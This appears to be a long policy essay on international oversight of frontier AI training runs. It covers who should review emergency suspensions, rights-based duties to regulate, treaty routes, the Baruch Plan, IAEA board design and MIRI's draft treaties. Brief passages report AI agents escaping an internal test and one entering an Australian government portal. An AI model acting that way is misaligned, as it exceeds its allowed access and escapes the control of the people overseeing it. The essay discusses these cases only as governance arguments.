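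Under a workable timetable, the reviewer might receive the whole file within three days and have to issue a provisional ruling within 14. After 60 days the suspension would lapse unless the body produced evidence to which the developer could respond. Judges can work at roughly this speed. Anthropic sued over its designation on 9 March 2026 and won a temporary injunction 17 days later, although the final judgment took until late August. The suspension order should also let safety staff keep working on the system. Rozenshtein warned that export controls on foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

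### Three kinds of reviewer

A full court would give the developer the most protection, and the nearest example for AI is judicial review under the EU's AI Act. Before the Commission fines the developer of a general-purpose model, it must send its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The developer then has two months to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, and can appeal from there to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. If the Commission orders a company to restrict or withdraw a model, they can annul an unlawful order but cannot write a new one. The General Court's rules also let judges consider security-sensitive material that they withhold from one side.

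Going to court does not suspend the Commission's order. A judge can do so if the case has some merit, the company faces serious and irreparable harm, and the balance of interests favours it. In March 2024 the Court of Justice's vice-president refused to suspend Amazon's obligation under another EU law to publish an archive of its advertisements. He accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but thought that years of delay would leave the public exposed to the risks the law was meant to reduce. An AI developer would presumably face the same argument. Final judgments can take many years. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel in 2009, and the General Court annulled the fine in 2022.

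A court for the model body could hear urgent cases faster than that, with technical experts sitting beside the judges, and could build public case law on what counts as a serious danger. But the founders would have to accept judges they could not easily correct, and the fate of the WTO's Appellate Body suggests that at least one large state would regret doing so.

An ombudsperson would be easier for governments to accept. She could question the intelligence service in private, order tests and speak to the developer without holding a trial. Her finding would stand unless governments overruled it, as under the UN's procedure for the Al-Qaida list, but the process would take weeks instead of months.

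The UN's rule that only a unanimous committee can overrule the Ombudsperson would work poorly for the model body. The developer's own government could end any suspension the ombudsperson doubted by withholding its vote. A two-thirds vote that excluded the host state and the state that supplied the intelligence would be safer. The model body's ombudsperson would also need a fixed term and her own budget, since the UN's Ombudsperson had neither. Even then, she could end a suspension but probably could not award compensation or strike down the rule behind it.

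Using national courts would require no new institution, because the host government has to enforce every suspension and the developer can sue that government. Under equivalent protection, judges would hold back while the model body's own review worked properly. This gives the body a reason to review its orders well, but it would leave most of the power with the courts of two countries, since most frontier developers are American or Chinese. The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v Texas* (2008) that even a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind American courts without legislation. Chinese judges answer to the Communist Party, so a developer out of favour could expect little help from them, while a well-connected one might be treated too leniently. A villager in Kenya who feared the run could not realistically sue in either country.

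The ombudsperson seems the best reviewer for the first 60 days, when speed matters most and the evidence is mostly secret. A small court could take over if the body wanted a longer suspension or the developer claimed compensation. National courts would step in only if the other two failed. This arrangement is slower for developers than an informal deal with a minister, and more trouble for the body than having no review. But the June directive had no formal review beforehand either. Kessler told Congress that it had not gone through the interagency process for licences and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

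### When rights require a suspension

If only developers can appeal, review will correct the body when it is too strict but never when it is too lenient. Officials would learn that they can avoid being overruled by not restricting training runs. Human rights can also support the opposite complaint, that a public authority has failed to protect people.

The most prominent recent example is *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights on 9 April 2024. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that heatwaves endangered them and that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. By 16 votes to one, the court found a violation of the right to private and family life. It reasoned that because climate change was a serious and well-established threat that Switzerland knew about, the state had to adopt and apply rules capable of reducing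 it. Switzerland had not set a proper limit on its total emissions and had missed an earlier target. The court gave states little freedom over whether to have such targets but a lot over how to meet them.

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice reached the related conclusion that a state may break international law by failing to regulate its companies' emissions adequately. The court relied on the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. This is a duty of *due diligence*, so a state must make serious efforts, including regulating private companies, but need not guarantee success. Scientific uncertainty does not justify delay.

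Neither ruling mentions AI, and their reasoning only partly applies to it. That reasoning depends heavily on agreed science, which is still missing for AI. But in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. A court could use the declaration to show that its signatories knew of the danger, but would find it harder to decide how much regulation was enough, because AI has no equivalent of a carbon budget.

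Causation is easier to argue for AI than for climate change, because a government that hosts a dangerous training run can stop that run by itself. Switzerland emits a tiny share of the world's greenhouse gases, so it could say that its own cuts would hardly affect a heatwave.

An older Strasbourg case may be a better precedent. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the court held that the right to life requires states to regulate dangerous activities, including their licensing and supervision. This reasoning does not depend on a global scientific consensus. The invented case would closely resemble *Öneryıldız* if inspectors had reported a specific danger and the host government had ignored them.

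The main obstacle is territorial jurisdiction. On the day of the Swiss judgment, the same court refused to hear a complaint by six young Portuguese people against 32 other countries, because those countries had no jurisdiction over them. A Portuguese citizen could not use the Convention against the United States either, because the United States is not a party to it. She could sue Portugal for failing to protect her, but Portugal can do little about an AI system being trained in the United States.

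The duty states owe each other covers cross-border harm better. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. After an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal in 2026, Australia could in principle have asked whether the United States had taken reasonable care. It would have had trouble proving significant harm, because the agent reached no sensitive personal data. Governments also disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015, a UN expert group listed a similar rule only as a voluntary norm.

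The climate cases therefore support a duty to have some working system of oversight and to act on specific warnings, but they do not show that states must create the model body or that the body must suspend any particular run. Even a clear ruling may not change much by itself. Two months after the Swiss women won, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

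The court's approach to standing is still useful. It denied standing to the four women who had also complained as individuals but granted it to their association, which existed to defend people affected by climate change and could genuinely represent them. The model body could let accredited associations challenge a refusal to suspend a run. They would need to know about the decision, so the body would have to publish a short notice each time it closed an investigation. The reviewer should be able to order a fresh inspection, and a temporary suspension if the evidence met the standard the body itself has to meet.

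### Evidence on review and speed

Opinions on the June directive still depend mostly on how people judge the original danger. The R Street Institute calls it the kind of mandatory clearance that the president's own executive order had ruled out ten days earlier. Loveless describes a pro-government reading in which the export-control system worked as intended. Publishing the Amazon report and the government's assessment, with the dangerous details removed, would let independent experts say whether the 18 days prevented anything.

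Suspensions of training runs will be rare, so collecting statistics on them would take years. Governments could learn sooner from exercises. They could give judges and engineers with security clearance the files from old export-control and sanctions cases in which the truth later came out, mixed with invented cases with known answers, and allow them 14 days to decide. Some panels would see the secret evidence and others only a summary. If panels that saw all the evidence still allowed many dangerous runs, the sceptics would be right that review weakens oversight, and the body should keep the final decision on emergency suspensions. If those panels identified most of the false alarms and allowed few dangerous runs, it would be hard to defend a suspension that nobody outside the body had checked.

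## Which states must agree, and to what text

Compute thresholds and appeals work only in countries that have joined the model body. The body could do little without the United States and China, yet an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory in either country could do damage anywhere. The founders would have to choose between a text that both governments might accept and one that gives everyone at risk a say.

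States could reach agreement by four main routes. The United States and China could make an agreement first, perhaps with a few other countries that have strong AI developers or make advanced chips. A larger group could adopt a *framework convention*, which sets out general duties and leaves the details to later treaties called protocols. Governments could found a new UN agency, or they could write an oversight body into a revised UN Charter or a world constitution.

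| Route | Whom it binds | How long comparable texts took | What a holdout can block | Who lacks a voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among capable states | The states that sign, at first perhaps two | Nearly five years of talks for the 1963 test ban; nine, on and off, for the START arms treaty of 1991 | Either main power can block everything | Almost every country at risk |
| Framework convention with protocols | States that ratify the convention and, separately, each protocol | About two years of talks for the Council of Europe's AI treaty; nearly 13 years from the climate convention to the Kyoto Protocol's entry into force | Only its own participation, unless negotiators insist on consensus | Poor states that cannot staff several negotiations |
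| New UN agency | States that ratify its founding treaty | Under four years for the IAEA, from proposal to entry into force; ten for the IMO, from adoption to entry into force | Entry into force, if the treaty requires that state's ratification | People whose own governments do not represent them |
| Clause in the UN Charter | Every UN member | 20 months for the quickest amendment; none since 1973 | Everything, if it is a permanent member of the Security Council | Smaller states, which an amendment binds even if they vote against it |

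The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, shows the appeal of starting with a few states and a limited agreement. American, Soviet and British negotiators finished it in Moscow in ten days, after setting aside the dispute over inspections that had held up a complete ban. More than 100 other states later joined, but France and China refused and kept testing in the open air until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The three founders could detect such tests from a distance, which would be much harder with an AI training run.

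A two-state agreement on AI might not hold for long. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a rough estimate from 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else did. If that is roughly right, the two governments would have less time to bring in other states than most of the treaties in the table took.

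*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, proposes a framework convention for AI. CIGI, the Canadian think tank that published the paper, lists three subjects in its summary: sharing AI's benefits, reducing its risks and making legitimate choices about its future. Starting with a framework convention worked well for the ozone layer, where the Montreal Protocol followed two and a half years later. On climate change, the United States ratified the framework convention but never the Kyoto Protocol, which contained the binding limits on emissions.

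Broad texts also tend to lose their binding force during negotiations. At an AI summit in India in February 2026, 12 governments, including the United States, initially refused to sign the closing declaration. According to Expreso's *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026), they signed once the text called its guidelines voluntary and non-binding. Euractiv's *88 de țări au semnat cel mai mare acord diplomatic din istorie* (2026) counts 88 signatories, including China. The Council of Europe's treaty is binding but provides for no inspectors. Its negotiation took roughly two years from spring 2022, according to GPPi's *global ai regulation at a time of transformation* (2026).

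A UN agency with the model body's powers would need its own treaty, because the General Assembly can create a panel but cannot authorise it to give states orders. The founders can make the treaty's entry into force depend on ratification by the states that matter most. The IMO's 1948 treaty needed 21 ratifications, including seven from countries with at least a million tons of shipping, and meeting that requirement took ten years.

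China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization without waiting for the United States, its main rival, to join. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that the founders signed on 16 July 2026 and included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and 12 Asian ones. The headquarters will be in Shanghai, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). The United States is not among the signatories that AsiaOne names. Without it, even an organisation with inspectors could oversee only one of the two main AI powers.

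The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that a single institution is unlikely to be able to govern AI alone. It predicts several overlapping bodies, some open to every state and others limited to small coalitions that can act faster. For example, a coalition might carry out inspections while a universal body handles scientific assessments. The paper also warns that dissatisfied governments can then pick the forum they like best or create a rival one.

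### The Baruch Plan

Governments faced a similar choice in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. That March, a group under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power corporation, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Its advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would fail, because a country could too easily switch its own plants from making fuel to making bomb material. If the authority alone could lawfully run such plants, finding one run by anyone else would prove a violation.

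President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN in June. Baruch added swift punishment for any state that broke the rules, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss controls. It also insisted on keeping its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The talks continued without result, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

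The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its own project while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. The United States could usually count on a majority at the UN, so giving up the veto would have meant letting American allies vote on punishing Moscow. Washington, meanwhile, was unwilling to disarm on the word of a closed dictatorship.

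Historians dispute whether a better offer would have succeeded. Acheson later wrote that the language about punishment was almost certain to prevent Soviet acceptance, and some historians see the plan as a way for the United States to keep its monopoly while appearing generous. Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither government would take the risks the other demanded. David Holloway, who drew on Soviet sources for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. Holloway's view seems the most likely, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, months before the plan existed.

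AI differs in that both main powers already have frontier developers, so they could accept limits at the same time, and neither would have to trust a rival with a monopoly. The United States would still lose more because it is ahead, and the 2025 draft treaty lists the loss of that lead among its drawbacks.

### Seats for the most advanced

The International Atomic Energy Agency lacks most of the powers Baruch wanted. It owns no mines and cannot punish anyone. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957.

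Each of the agency's roughly 180 members has one vote in its general conference, but a board of 35 governors makes most of the important decisions, including whether a state has broken its inspection agreement. Every year the outgoing board gives seats to the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight regions has none of those ten, the board also gives a seat to the most advanced member there. In practice this fills 13 seats, and the conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, with a share for each region.

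This gives up some equality to get the advanced states to take part. They can expect to stay on the board, while most members have to wait their turn. But the elected members outnumber them, and no state has a veto. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the advanced states a second advantage. The five nuclear-armed states it recognises decide which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors, while the other parties must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. An AI body could reasonably copy the reserved seats, but copying this exemption as well would leave out the American and Chinese data centres that most need inspection.

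Choosing the "most advanced" states is partly political. In 1977 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had a more developed nuclear industry but was under apartheid rule. The formula is also hard to change. In 1999 members agreed to enlarge the board to 43 seats, but too few have ratified the amendment for it to take effect. An AI body would need a faster way to update its list of advanced states, because a country without a leading developer today might have one in three years.

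### Texts written for AI

Several groups have drafted treaties to halt or limit the most capable AI systems. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed that states regulate AI development above one limit on computing power and forbid it above a higher one. By June 2026, after the American government had forced Anthropic to switch off two models, Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* was calling for an outright ban, because no technical way to control superintelligence was in sight.

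The two most detailed drafts come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of AI much more capable than humans. One accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the institute's technical team published the other in November 2025. The table compares both drafts with the 2024 plan for a constituent assembly in Guerreschi and Savio's *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*.

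| | The book's draft | MIRI's November draft | Constituent assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Any state that joins | The United States and China lead; the aim is to include every state | As few as seven states begin, and others join them |
| Voting | One vote each in the conference; a council of 15 decides mostly by majority | A council of two decides by consensus | The charter binds once 65 percent of participants ratify it; the United States and China might get somewhat more weight |
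| Verification | A council majority can order an inspection at short notice | American and Chinese inspectors approve larger training runs; both governments must agree to a short-notice inspection | For the assembly to decide |
| Exit | 12 months' notice, with checks that the state cannot build dangerous AI afterwards | 12 months' notice, with removal or destruction of the state's large chip clusters | For the assembly to decide |

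The first two differ most in their councils. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article III reserves five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and fills ten by election. None of the 15 members has a veto, so eight votes could send inspectors into an American data centre. The November draft replaces this with a council of the United States and China, and the two can add other members. It argues that these two governments matter most and that an agreement is easier to adjust when fewer parties must consent.

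That is probably more realistic, but it gives each power a veto over short-notice inspections of its own sites. A finding that someone has broken the agreement also needs both votes, so neither government could be found in breach without its own consent. The agreement would instead rely on each power running its own intelligence effort, stationing inspectors in the other's facilities, and being free to leave if it suspected cheating. This might work between two rivals that can retaliate.

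Other members would have no such protection. A British university that wanted to train a system with more than 10²² operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Amendments would take effect for every party as soon as the two council members agreed on them. A government that objected could leave, but only by giving up its large chip clusters, and the other parties might still use force if they thought it was building superintelligence.

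The November draft allows these attacks as a last resort, against both members and non-members. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as a way to avoid war, because governments that fear superintelligence might attack if they had no alternative. But a treaty between some states cannot set aside the UN Charter's ban on force, and few international lawyers accept a right to strike first against a danger that is not imminent. To be lawful, the attacks would need either the Security Council's authorisation, which any of the other three permanent members could veto, or a much wider reading of self-defence than most governments accept.

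*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes its drafters as not well versed in international law and offers its text as an illustration. The November draft also concedes that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

Guerreschi and Savio would instead start with states that are weak in AI. Their model is the 1786 Annapolis meeting, where delegates from five American states called for the convention that wrote the US Constitution the next year. According to *Harnessing AI*, a page from the same initiative, the new assembly would draft a treaty for an organisation to develop, regulate and share safe AI and ban unsafe AI. Guerreschi and Savio hope the participants would gain bargaining power even if the United States and China stayed away.

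The comparison with the American founding is weaker than they suggest. Nine of 13 states is 69 percent, close to their 65 percent, but the Constitution took effect only among the states that ratified it. Rhode Island held out until May 1790 and gave in after the Senate passed a bill to cut off its trade. The other states surrounded it and bought its goods. Seven countries without a frontier AI developer would have no comparable leverage over the United States or China, though a group that included the European Union might.

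A framework convention could keep reluctant states partly involved. The Völkerrechtsblog post on AI organisations suggests a separate protocol, with its own voting rules, for a facility that evaluates frontier models. A government could reject that protocol and still join the convention. The post also points to the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose members may depart from a safety standard if they notify the organisation. Under a similar rule for AI, other members would at least learn which countries had refused inspections.

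### Reaching the companies

Treaties usually bind companies through their governments. Under MIRI's November draft, a state must not permit anyone within its jurisdiction to exceed the training limits. If a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third, the draft makes each of the three states responsible for its part.

The Chemical Weapons Convention works in much the same way, and it gives international inspectors access to private chemical plants. A treaty can therefore open private companies to inspection. But when Congress put the convention into American law in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A similar exception for AI could cover almost every frontier laboratory, so the model body's treaty would have to forbid such an exception.

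International law rarely gives companies duties directly. Even the UN treaty on business and human rights, which governments have been negotiating since 2014, would mostly require states to regulate companies. The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, comes closer. It signs contracts with companies that a member state sponsors, and it can fine a company or suspend its rights for a serious breach. But in April 2025 The Metals Company, whose subsidiaries held such contracts, applied instead for mining permits from the United States, which has never joined the seabed treaty. Contracts with companies therefore help only if no government outside the system will give those companies permits.

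Bayer tries to avoid this dependence in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*. Her organisation would start with the European Union and have companies as members alongside states, researchers and campaigners. It would license the interfaces (APIs) through which other software uses a powerful model, and a company that broke the rules would lose its licence. States could veto the basic standards but not their technical enforcement.

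This would be faster than waiting for treaties, and a developer that earns money from API customers would have a reason to comply. But Bayer acknowledges it could miss systems that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test in July 2026, and losing an API licence would not have stopped them. Someone with legal power over the data centre, normally the host state, still has to be able to shut the run down.

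The model body could use both methods. Governments would have a duty to enforce suspensions, and each licence would be a contract in which the developer accepted inspections and got a right to appeal. A developer could then challenge a suspension without asking its government to bring the case. But the contract would probably be of little use if the government ordered the developer to keep inspectors out.

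### How the variants judge the routes

None of the theorists has chosen between these routes for AI, so the following judgements are inferences from their general views.

A functionalist would see an advantage in a two-state agreement, because a decision is easier to reach when only one other government has to consent. But the voting model that Trachtman borrowed from Buchanan and Tullock counts the costs to the members who vote, and here many of the costs would fall on everyone else. Functionalists would therefore want rules on how new members gain seats on the council and what it may impose on states outside it. MIRI's November draft leaves both largely to the council.

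Normative constitutionalists would disagree. Kumm might tolerate a pact between two governments as a first step against a cross-border danger, but the pact would do badly on his test of fair procedure because most of the people it affected could not hold either government to account. De Wet, who relies on the practice of states in general, would find a broad framework convention more useful, even one with weak duties. Peters would probably ask what hearings and published reasons a small council owed outsiders in the meantime.

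Supporters of a global text would prefer a clause in the UN Charter, but two of the five governments that could veto it are the ones the oversight body most needs to limit. Some might turn to the constituent assembly instead, but its constitution would mostly limit states with little advanced AI to regulate until the main AI powers joined.

### Whether the main powers accept inspection

Much of this dispute depends on whether the United States and China would accept any binding inspection. Neither country has accepted it for AI so far, and neither the Bridgetown call nor the Second Committee's text would require it.

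The history of nuclear arms control suggests that a state's refusal need not be permanent. For decades the Soviet Union treated foreign inspectors as spies. In 1986 it agreed to inspections of its military exercises, and by 1988 American inspectors were living outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. A new leader and an expensive arms race had changed the Soviet position. But the 1986 agreement came forty years after the Baruch Plan, and if the faster forecasts for AI are right, states will have far less time.

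A small trial would be more informative than another declaration. Each government could name one data centre and promise to admit the other's inspectors within 24 hours of a request, the deadline for short-notice inspections in MIRI's November draft. The inspectors would confirm that the declared chips were there and check what they were running. The promise should be binding, so that a refusal would have diplomatic consequences.

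If the US and Chinese governments kept the promise for a year, there would be a good case for building the model body around them and adding elected seats as other countries joined. If they refused even this, other states could get at most a broad convention with incident reports and shared testing methods for now. Those states would then have little reason to offer the United States and China reserved seats or a veto, since they would give up equality without getting inspections in return.
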